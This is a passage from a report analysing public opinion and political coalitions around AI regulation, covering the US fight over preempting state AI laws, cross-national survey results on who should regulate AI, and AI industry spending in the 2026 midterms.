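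The FRONTIER Act would override those state laws too, and Hashim thought the draft better on company security. But in June Anthropic had said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, which included fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

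Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company that the executive branch had singled out and that now wanted protection from it. In June the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, an order one would not expect from a captured regulator. But even on Hashim's account, self-interest shaped the bill. The draft is evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, because light rules do little to keep out rivals. It is evidence for the version that safety advocates and the left prefer.

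### Who would pay for a delay

Testing before release also delays models, and the delay would hurt the leading labs most. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by Willison (2026), explained that a lab recovers much of the cost of a top model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a four-week review uses up a fifth of it. A company selling an older or cheaper model loses much less by waiting. Amodei also said that the testing process Anthropic supports is stricter for the most advanced models.

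The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one is harder to judge. If one lab is 120 days ahead of its closest rival, a 90-day wait that applies only to the leader cuts the lead to 30 days. If both have to wait, the lead stays at 120 days. Amodei says Anthropic's preferred version would slow the best models but not those catching up. Karpf's suspicion of a winning company that wants to slow the race would be justified if Congress slowed everyone equally, but much less so if it followed Amodei's description.

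### Whether voters share the suspicion

Neither of the two surveys below asked people whether AI rules mainly protect the public, large companies or the government, so they offer only indirect evidence of whether voters believe the charge. If voters saw safety rules as a means of elite control, we would expect Republicans, whose leaders have made the charge most loudly, to oppose tests before release. We would also expect people who distrust institutions to want fewer rules than other people do, even when they think AI is dangerous.

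The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, when Sacks had been making his charge for eight months. Of those surveyed, 68% supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release, as did 63% of independents. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports more of the survey's results.

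| Support for… | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal government review before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Required guardrails | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Congress addressing loss of control | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| A guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Not building AI until it is controllable | 84% | 83% | 1 |

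The institute's margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 3.09 for a simple random sample of the same size, which implies a design effect of about 1.85 (the square of 4.2/3.09). If each party had about 350 respondents, the formula used earlier for Annenberg's party gap gives a margin of about 9 points on the first gap. The 12-point gap on government review is therefore probably real, while the others could be due to chance. Republican support was 8 points lower for a government review than for mandatory tests. Some Republicans may dislike putting officials in charge, though the two questions probably differed in other ways too.

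Nearly two-thirds of Republicans wanted the review, so the first prediction fails. The poll is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because the sponsor chose questions that mentioned neither the cost nor the companies that favoured the review. On 2 June Trump had also signed an order asking developers to submit their models for government review voluntarily, so a Republican could see the review as the president's own policy. But Annenberg, which does not campaign for AI rules, also found that very few Republicans objected to too much regulation.

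The second prediction requires a survey that measured trust, perceived risk and support for rules in the same people. The one that Bullock and colleagues analysed did so in the summer of 2023, two years before Sacks's post. Their full model estimates how far each belief moves support for slowing AI down while holding the others, and traits such as age and ideology, fixed. Everything is in standard deviations from the average:

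support = 0.49 × risk + 0.16 × trust in government − 0.14 × trust in companies − 0.18 × trust in AI systems

Someone who perceives risk one standard deviation above average and trusts government one standard deviation below average has predicted support of 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 above average, or about half a point on the survey's seven-point scale. Distrust of government reduces support, as predicted, but it would take about three standard deviations of distrust to cancel one of perceived risk. If the same person also distrusts the companies by one standard deviation, support rises to 0.47 above average, because the effects of distrusting government and distrusting companies almost cancel out.

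The effect of distrust may be even weaker, because the measure of trust in government mostly reflects belief in its ability to regulate. Bullock and colleagues also report results for the one question about trust itself. People who trusted governments less were more likely to want a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they also saw more risk and trusted the companies less. In a regression calculated from the published correlations, the effect of trust in government is about 0.04, close to zero, when risk and trust in companies are held fixed. People seem less likely to want rules if they think officials are incapable of regulating AI, but not if they merely distrust officials.

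Conservatives were no less supportive than liberals of slowing AI down and slightly more supportive of banning its most advanced forms, which also counts against Sacks's theory.

These results have limits as evidence about 2026. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans, which are more drastic than tests. Their model also assumes that perceived risk has the same effect on support among trusting and distrustful people, so it can't show whether some people see the danger but still refuse rules because they distrust whoever would write them. And since the presidency changed hands, Democrats have had less confidence than Republicans in federal regulation. If doubts about the regulator strongly reduced support for rules, Democrats should now want them less than Republicans do, but they wanted more regulation in every 2026 poll that asked.

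## How the divides differ from country to country

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where two parties hold nearly every elected office and confidence in AI regulation shifts with the party that holds the presidency. In other countries, the link between politics and opinion on AI can be weaker or reversed.

### Seven countries compared

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They estimated how much each trait changes agreement, on a seven-point scale, that AI "requires regulation", holding the other traits and the country constant. An asterisk marks a figure that chance could easily explain.

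| Comparison | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| High education rather than low | 0.66 |
| Sees AI as a risk rather than an opportunity | 0.63 |
| High income rather than low | 0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18 to 34 | 0.60 |
| Answered three factual questions about AI correctly | 0.26 |
| High trust in technology firms rather than low | 0.13* |
| High trust in government rather than low | 0.12* |
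| On the left rather than in the centre | 0.09* |
| On the right rather than in the centre | −0.04* |

Left and right differ by about 0.13 points, roughly a fifth of the difference between people who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity. Trust in government and in technology firms matter about as little as ideology. Education, income and age each make about as much difference as perceived risk.

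Support for regulation doesn't rise steadily with worry about AI. People who put themselves at the midpoint between risk and opportunity supported regulation 0.21 points less than people who saw an opportunity. Some people probably choose the middle answer to everything when they have no view. The survey also asked about risk and regulation close together at the start and about ideology at the end, which may have strengthened the link between risk and support for regulation.

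The weak result for ideology doesn't rule out a party divide. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on the left or right using three economic questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and someone on the economic left can still vote for a right-wing populist party. The same answers also mean different things in different countries. A Chinese respondent who favours public ownership agrees with the ruling party's official ideology, while an American who does is on the left wing of the opposition.

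Their model also gives a single figure for ideology across all seven countries, which could hide opposite patterns. Suppose being on the left raised support by 0.5 points in three countries and lowered it by 0.3 in the other four. The average would be

(3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.3) / 7 ≈ 0.04

which looks like no effect at all.

### What kind of rules people prefer

The same respondents took part in a conjoint experiment like the one on jobs and prices described earlier. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

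Respondents chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety, an effect about four times as large as that of either other feature. The countries differed more on who should make the rules.

| Country | Average support for regulation (1–7) | Aim preferred | Rule-maker preferred | Level preferred | Interviews after allowing for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National | about 1,930 |
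| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International | about 440 |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference | about 1,910 |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International | about 1,960 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International | about 1,180 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International | about 310 |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International | about 310 |

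The last column shows how much each sample is really worth. Online panels reach few people with little schooling, so the survey company gave the few it did reach a lot of weight. In India the largest weight was 17.36 and the smallest 0.28, which means that one respondent could count as much as 62 others. With weights that average 1 and have a standard deviation of s, a sample of n people carries roughly as much information as n / (1 + s²) equally weighted ones. For India that is

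2,060 / (1 + 2.39²) ≈ 307

"No clear preference" in India or South Africa may mean only that the sample was too small to detect one. The British sample has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right, but they found only limited support for this. Social position mattered more. They compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The privileged group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. A politician who promised to protect ordinary people from AI would match the views of the less privileged group, but one who promised a powerful new regulator might not.

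### Older surveys in Germany, Toronto and Israel

Three surveys from 2023 each found a different relation between left-right political position and attitudes to AI, though they are too old to describe opinion now.

In Germany, the left was slightly more supportive of AI regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people, conducted from 26 to 28 June 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. It used a Bayesian network, a map of which survey answers help to predict others. Software finds the map that best fits the data, and researchers can fix one answer, such as an intention to vote for the left, to see how the probabilities of the others change.

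In this network, 94% of left-wing voters wanted legal requirements for AI, as did 88% of right-wing voters and 84% of everyone else, including non-voters. With nine in ten Germans in favour, party could make little difference. Even among people who thought the planned EU rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. The network groups all right-wing voters together, so it can't show whether supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany (AfD) differed from mainstream conservatives.

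Cremaschi and colleagues built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, including those who saw both in each. Voting intention helped to predict support for legal requirements only in the risk group. The two groups were similar in size, so a shortage of respondents probably doesn't explain the difference. If the pattern were general, a public that grew more worried about AI could also become more divided by party. But the direction of influence is an assumption, because the team set the software to let politics influence views on regulation and not the reverse.

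In Toronto, people further to the right were slightly more supportive of AI. *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, by Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, used a survey of about 5,400 residents taken after the city's mayoral election in the summer of 2023. Residents one standard deviation further to the right were, on average, 0.04 standard deviations more supportive of using AI and 0.08 more supportive of encouraging it. These links are unlikely to be due to chance, but in this survey ideology explained less than 1% of the variation in either answer.

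The larger differences were between parties. Voters for the centrist Liberals were 0.09 standard deviations more supportive of AI than the average respondent, and voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party were 0.08 less supportive. Voters for the People's Party, a small right-wing populist party, were the least supportive among the five main parties, at 0.48 below average. Only 76 of them answered, but they were still clearly below average given the margin of error of about 0.23. The sample wasn't random, and about 78% of respondents placed themselves left of centre.

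Mansell and colleagues suggest that voters at both ends of the political spectrum fear losing their jobs to automation, though they didn't test this. That explanation would fit Borwein and colleagues' finding that people who expected AI to replace workers leaned towards the New Democrats in Canada and the Republicans in the United States.

In Israel the left and centre supported AI more than the right did, but the survey was about AI as a tool of government. Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024), in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis from 3 to 5 April 2023. On a scale from 1 to 6, support for using AI in government decisions averaged 3.14 on the centre-left and 2.85 on the right. Both averages were below the midpoint of 3.5, so the centre-left was less opposed than the right rather than enthusiastic.

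The survey took place while a right-wing government was trying to weaken the courts and after large protests had broken out. Centre-left respondents rated their warmth towards that government at 12 out of 100, compared with 49 on the right. Centre-left respondents who felt able to influence politics were also less willing to let AI help make decisions. This suggests that AI appealed partly as a check on politicians they disliked, much as some dissatisfied Germans in König's survey were more open to AI replacing politicians. A similar survey under a left-wing government could show whether the difference comes from ideology or from being in opposition.

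### Democracies and autocracies

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper from Hungary, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found that people in more democratic countries accepted AI less and thought it less trustworthy. They combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with a democracy score from 0 to 10 for each country.

Acceptance of AI was lower in more democratic countries, but much of this pattern comes from other differences between the countries. Without adjustments, each extra point of democracy went with 0.133 points less acceptance. After Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for age, education, income, knowledge of AI and similar factors, the figure fell to 0.046. A country scoring 9 for democracy would then be 0.28 points less accepting than one scoring 3, compared with 0.80 before the adjustment. The adjusted link between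 democracy and trust in AI was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The remaining link between weaker democracy and greater acceptance of AI held up in several checks, including one that removed four undemocratic countries with unusually high acceptance, among them China and Saudi Arabia. It also held when Kiss and Rosa-García used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so AI's effect on politics can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that people used to unexplained decisions from officials may mind them less from machines.

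This comparison can't show which people within a country accept AI, because each country is a single data point. People who accept AI may also want strict rules on it. Among the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, China had the highest average support for regulation and the weakest preference for safety over innovation.

### Whom populist parties' supporters trust

The political divide is clearer over which government should regulate AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) draws on a Pew survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, conducted from January to April 2025, and on Pew's American surveys. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

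In nine European countries, people who viewed a right-wing populist party favourably trusted the EU less than people who viewed that party unfavourably.

| Party | Trust the EU: favourable to the party | Trust the EU: unfavourable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany | 43% | 78% | −35 |
| Sweden Democrats | 39% | 60% | −21 |
| Fidesz, Hungary | 45% | 65% | −20 |
| Law and Justice, Poland | 32% | 51% | −19 |
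| Reform UK | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| Vox, Spain | 50% | 65% | −15 |
| Greek Solution | 27% | 42% | −15 |
| National Rally, France | 38% | 52% | −14 |
| Party for Freedom, Netherlands | 60% | 72% | −12 |

Pew Research Center found a 21-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in trust in the EU, which would rank near the top of this table. The comparison is loose because Americans are grouped by the party they identify with and Europeans by whether they like a particular party.

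Differences between countries are as large as differences between parties. In the Netherlands, 60% of the Party for Freedom's admirers trusted the EU, compared with 52% of the National Rally's opponents in France. A populist party's supporters can therefore trust the EU less than other people in their country do and still mostly accept it as a regulator.

These answers probably reflect feelings about the EU more than views on AI. In Poland, 61% of people who liked the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who disliked it. That gap was more than twice as wide as the one between supporters and opponents of Law and Justice. In Britain, 67% of people educated beyond secondary school trusted the EU on AI, compared with 49% of others, a gap about as wide as the one between supporters and opponents of Reform UK.

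In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did. The gap was widest in Australia, at 38 points (53% on the right and 15% on the left). In the United States itself, the gap between conservatives and liberals was 25 points. European supporters of right-wing populist parties also tended to trust the US more than other people in their countries did.

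Some of this is probably sympathy for Donald Trump, who took office twelve days after Pew began interviews outside the United States. Turkey was the only country where the left was more trusting, by 30% to 16%. Its president came from the right, but Turkish conservatives had their own reasons to distrust Washington. Being on the right therefore isn't enough to make people trust a right-wing American government.

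Trust in China to regulate AI differs more by age than by party. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) lists 19 countries where adults under 35 were more likely to trust China than adults aged 50 and over were. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21% of the older group.

### Speech laws and the quarrel between Washington and Brussels

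Right-wing populists in several countries already campaign against laws on online speech. Alternative for Germany opposes the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as censorship. Reform UK promised in July 2025 to repeal Britain's Online Safety Act. In 2023, allies of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro fought a bill on online disinformation that they called the "censorship bill".

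A party can oppose speech rules and still support safety tests for AI, and its voters may want limits on AI companies, as Reform voters in Stone's survey tended to.

Republicans in Washington have made European speech law into an international dispute. The House Judiciary Committee published a staff report on it on 3 February 2026. The committee's press release, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), accuses the European Commission, the EU's executive, of pressing social media companies in more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020. The committee argues that because platforms apply many of their rules worldwide, European pressure led them to remove Americans' posts on COVID-19, migration and transgender issues.

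The committee bases this on internal company documents it subpoenaed. These can show that employees felt under pressure, but a company might have removed some of the same posts anyway. The committee also claims that the Commission "disproportionately targets conservative content". Establishing that would require knowing how many posts of each political leaning broke the rules and how many the Commission complained about.

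The committee's most concrete example is the Commission's December 2025 fine on X, which the committee calls retaliation for protecting free speech. The Commission denies censorship. It fined X because it judged that the paid blue tick misled users about which accounts were verified, that X's public record of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to data. None of these grounds depends on the opinions in a post, so the fine is poor evidence of a campaign against conservative views. The reasons for the fine have no bearing on the committee's separate claims about private meetings.

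All of this concerns social media, and the EU regulates AI mainly through a different law, the AI Act. But the committee's argument could easily be extended to chatbots. A company that trains a single model for all countries might build in refusals to satisfy European officials, and Americans would then get the same refusals. The White House budget office already lets agencies ask AI suppliers what changes they made for foreign governments. A company could avoid this by using different settings in different markets, as many online services do, if that were cheap enough.

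The dispute gives American Republicans and European populists a shared opponent in the EU. That could lead people who distrust the EU as a regulator of speech to oppose all its AI rules, including those on safety. Pew's surveys came before the committee's report and don't show whether this has happened.

### What might explain the differences

Control of government is the best-supported explanation. In most of the countries Pew studied, people who supported a governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI. The American results fit this, and the Israeli ones may too. It explains trust in the EU less well. Fidesz governed Hungary at the time of the survey, yet its supporters were 20 points less likely than its opponents to trust the EU. Orbán's long quarrel with Brussels probably mattered more to them than his being in power.

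The number of parties affects how a divide looks in a survey. In a country with four equally large parties, two on the left and two on the right, support for an AI rule might be 40% in the outer party on each side and 60% in the two central ones. Left and right would then be tied at 50%, yet knowing a person's party would raise the chance of guessing their opinion correctly from 50% to 60%. Toronto looked a little like this, with lower support for AI in both the New Democratic Party and the People's Party. In a two-party system, these voters would have to join one of the two large parties, where their views would be harder to see.

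Existing rules also change what people are judging. In a 2023 German survey, 49% called the planned EU rules appropriate, 32% not strict enough and 11% too strict. In Annenberg's 2026 surveys, most Americans said their government had done too little. The difference may be partly because the EU had proposed a specific law, but the surveys were three years apart and only 23% of the German respondents had heard of the EU rules. A law also gives opponents something to attack, particularly a party that already campaigns against the institution behind it.

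Trust in institutions does not reliably predict who people want to write the rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with weaker states are more open to self-regulation by firms. Brazil fits this pattern, since only 36% of Brazilians in Pew's survey trusted their country to regulate AI and Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms. But 89% of Indians and 64% of South Africans trusted their countries, and neither public clearly preferred government rules. Americans did prefer government rules, though only 44% trusted their country to regulate AI. The small effective samples in India and South Africa may account for part of the mismatch.

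Fewer than half of Indians had heard or read anything about AI (14% a lot and 32% a little), so many of the 89% who trusted India to regulate it were probably expressing confidence in their country rather than a view about AI. Kenya was the only other country in the survey where fewer than half had heard of AI.

Evidence on parties is thinnest in sub-Saharan Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. Pew's table of how much the left and right in each country differ in their trust in the United States includes Argentina, Brazil and Turkey, but no country from those regions. This could mean that left and right agree there, or that voters divide along other lines, such as religion, region or ethnicity. To find out, researchers would need to ask people about both AI and the parties and identities that matter in their country, using face-to-face interviews to reach those without internet access.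 They would also need to repeat the questions after a change of government.

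## What holds a cross-party coalition for AI oversight together, and what splits it

People can want the same AI rule for different reasons. A parent may want states to regulate AI because of what chatbots tell teenagers, a governor because the state would otherwise lose power to Washington, and a safety researcher because Congress has passed nothing stricter. Such a coalition can be broad because its members need to agree only on the rule, but it is also fragile because a different concession would satisfy each of them.

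A cross-party coalition for AI oversight is most useful for blocking bills, because its members need only agree that a bill is worse than current law. To pass a bill, they have to agree on a particular replacement for that law. In the American fight over preemption, the same people have managed to block legislation but have so far failed to pass any.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. A state that passed such a law would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Hours before passing the bill, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium's public opponents included state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan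 agreement on a key issue*.

These opponents had different interests to protect. State officials of both parties stood to lose some of their own powers. The conservative Institute for Family Studies had warned against preemption, and its surveys focus on harm to children. Anthropic also opposed the block, but conditionally. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that, according to WYSU (2026), opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". A donor with that position might accept a freeze with adequate safeguards, while a governor defending state power might reject one even then.

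Senators of both parties who backed AI oversight had some support from voters. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from April 2025, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Eichen and colleagues found that party made no significant difference once they adjusted for ideology, income, age and other traits. But adjusting for ideology makes the parties look more alike than they are, because ideology is a large part of what separates them.

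The 99 votes also overstate how many senators opposed preemption. Republican leaders were revising the bill to win over wavering members of their own party, so a senator who liked the moratorium still had a reason to drop it if it endangered the tax cuts. By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

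### Why the same coalition struggles to pass a law

A legislature can have a large majority against one bill and no majority for any other. In an invented example, 100 members are split into four equal blocs. One defends state power, one wants strong consumer and child protection, one fears catastrophe from the most powerful models, and one wants light rules for industry. Each bloc compares three bills with the present law, under which states may regulate and Congress has done nothing.

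| Bloc (25 members each) | Freeze state laws, add nothing | Freeze state laws, add federal audits | Federal minimum that states may exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State power | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Consumer and child protection | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Fear of catastrophe | Worse | Better | Better |
| Light rules for industry | Better | Better | Worse |
| Votes in favour | 25 | 50 | 50 |

The bare freeze loses 75 to 25. The other two bills tie 50 to 50 and also fail, so current law stays in place. The state-power bloc dislikes even the federal minimum, because a state that wants no AI rules would have to accept some.

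The bloc that fears an AI catastrophe determines how close the second bill comes to passing. If a sponsor offers that bloc audits, it leaves the coalition against the freeze, and its former allies can fairly complain that it traded away their state protections for something they had not asked for. Something like this happened in June 2026.

### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

After the second failure in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order tells the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it denies part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), opposes the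 order and argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The administration can sue states and withhold some money, but a state law stays in force until a court or Congress overrides it.

The administration has kept trying to override state AI laws, even without a statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

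Pressure can weaken state laws even if nobody wins in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The legislature had already amended the act, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

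On 4 June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft bill that combined the two measures most likely to split the coalition. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would have ordered audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Despite the audits, one safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

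The pair's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would take less power from states. It would bar them from placing new obligations on AI developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override only state laws less protective than itself.

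A federal floor would remove most of the reason for consumer groups to oppose the bill, but somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required developers to report every serious incident within 15 days, and a state required reports within three days but only when someone was hurt. Each law would be stricter in one respect. Leaving that question to the courts would postpone the dispute and keep the coalition together long enough to pass the bill.

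As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a freeze on state AI laws with no other provisions unlikely, but any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Safety against the race with China

A coalition that agrees AI is dangerous can still split over what to give up to reduce the danger. In a Politico poll of September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports Politico's finding that respondents split over whether to slow down if the United States might fall behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

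*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives figures from the same poll by 2024 vote, including answers on whether to pause AI development outright.

| Answer | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Pause development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Keep building powerful AI for its benefits | 28% | 40% | −12 |

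Politico surveyed just over 2,000 adults. If about 650 of them voted for each candidate, the margin of error on each gap would be at least 5 points. All three gaps are therefore probably real, but the sample is too small to tell whether the gap on a pause is wider than the gap on danger.

Harris voters favoured a pause by two to one, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided. A bill to pause AI would therefore divide Republican voters among themselves more than it would divide the two parties. Only 48% of the whole sample wanted a pause, whereas Annenberg found majorities in both parties for doing more to regulate AI.

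Support for ordinary AI rules seems to hold up better than support for a pause when voters consider competition with China. A voter can reasonably expect the country to stay ahead while testing its models, which is much harder to believe if it stops developing them. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that most of the 2,702 registered voters whom Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, described a December 2025 Fox News poll in which only 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Ortutay and Sanders reported that fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to compete with China.

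Agreements with other countries divide the parties more sharply than domestic rules do. In May 2026 Fox News found that 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put the public interest ahead of innovation. But 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 6 in 10 Republicans preferred to act independently. A treaty under which China also pauses would address the objection that a pause means losing the race, but campaigners who propose one may lose the support of the Republicans who were worried by that objection.

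Few voters would punish a politician for putting the AI race ahead of safety. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters in the summer of 2026, and 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, only about 2% did both. This means about 7% of those who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general. Because the figures are rounded, the true share could be a few points higher or lower, but fear of extinction clearly does not lead most people to base their vote on AI.

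### States, agencies, courts or outside testers

Members of the coalition can also agree on a rule but disagree about who should enforce it. Polls on whether that should be the federal government or the states appear to conflict. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology industry group, found that 75% of registered voters wanted a single national AI policy. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI at home and in businesses.

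Both results can be true. If the two polls had asked the same people, at least

75 + 62 − 100 = 37%

would have held both opinions. They could do so consistently by wanting a national minimum that states may exceed. TechNet's result is therefore weak support for a freeze, since its question did not ask people to give up their state's rules.

Voters don't assign responsibility for AI safeguards to any single body. In the May Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 54% gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people named both. Because the public has no preferred regulator, it is unlikely to save a bill that lawmakers abandon over who should regulate AI.

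An agency with its own staff could test models before release more directly than any of the alternatives. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported strong support in political battlegrounds for a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test. But an agency is also the option that most alarms people who remember the dispute over social media posts.

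Liability appeals to conservatives partly because courts can enforce it without new officials. Toscano and Stone asked voters which harms should bring "major financial fines or penalties" for an AI company, and support was higher for graver harms. About 70% supported penalties if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and the same share did if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Support was 69% for shutting down a power plant, 58% for a serious error in a legal case, and 43% for wrong help with schoolwork. But liability comes after the damage, and a company that caused a large enough disaster could not pay for it.

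Outside testing attracts the most agreement. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But "independent" doesn't specify who chooses the testers, who pays them and who can overrule them, and Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act differed on these points. Agreement on the principle will not be enough to pass a bill if there is a dispute about licensing auditors.

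The AI Policy Institute's June poll was a harder test of opinion on policy design because most of its policy questions were forced choices between each option and the strongest objection to it (AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026)). However, AIPI sponsored the poll and chose which objection was strongest.

### Campaign money and the midterms

The AI industry's largest political fund in 2026 was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It said that it and its affiliates, which include nonprofit groups, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS (2026) found $50.3 million in the super PAC's own filing.

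Fortune (2026) reported that by late June 2026, "pro-innovation" groups such as Leading the Future had spent $22 million on elections, and "pro-safety" groups such as Public First Action had spent nearly $28 million. Anthropic is a large donor to the pro-safety groups, so a voter who distrusts technology billionaires could see both sides as AI companies trying to buy influence in Congress. That makes the charge of regulatory capture easier to believe, whatever effect the rules would have.

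The two camps met directly in only one primary, a Democratic contest for a House seat in New York. Alex Bores, who supported AI safety rules, lost to Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against reading this as a simple victory for the industry's money or as a sign that other candidates would avoid the subject. The race is also weak evidence on whether AI rules can win votes across parties, because both candidates were Democrats.

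*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by October the industry's groups were changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. In November, the cryptocurrency and AI industries backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Across the twelve races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side, about 73% of the money, and $28.3 million on the winning side. White counted the two industries' money together, so these figures can't be credited to AI alone.

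The industries could still claim a high success rate because they also backed many candidates in safe seats. For example, a group that backs 50 certain winners and wins only 3 of 12 close races has backed the winner in 53 of 62 races, or 85%. White's fuller count nine days later, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), found that the industries had not lost any safe races.

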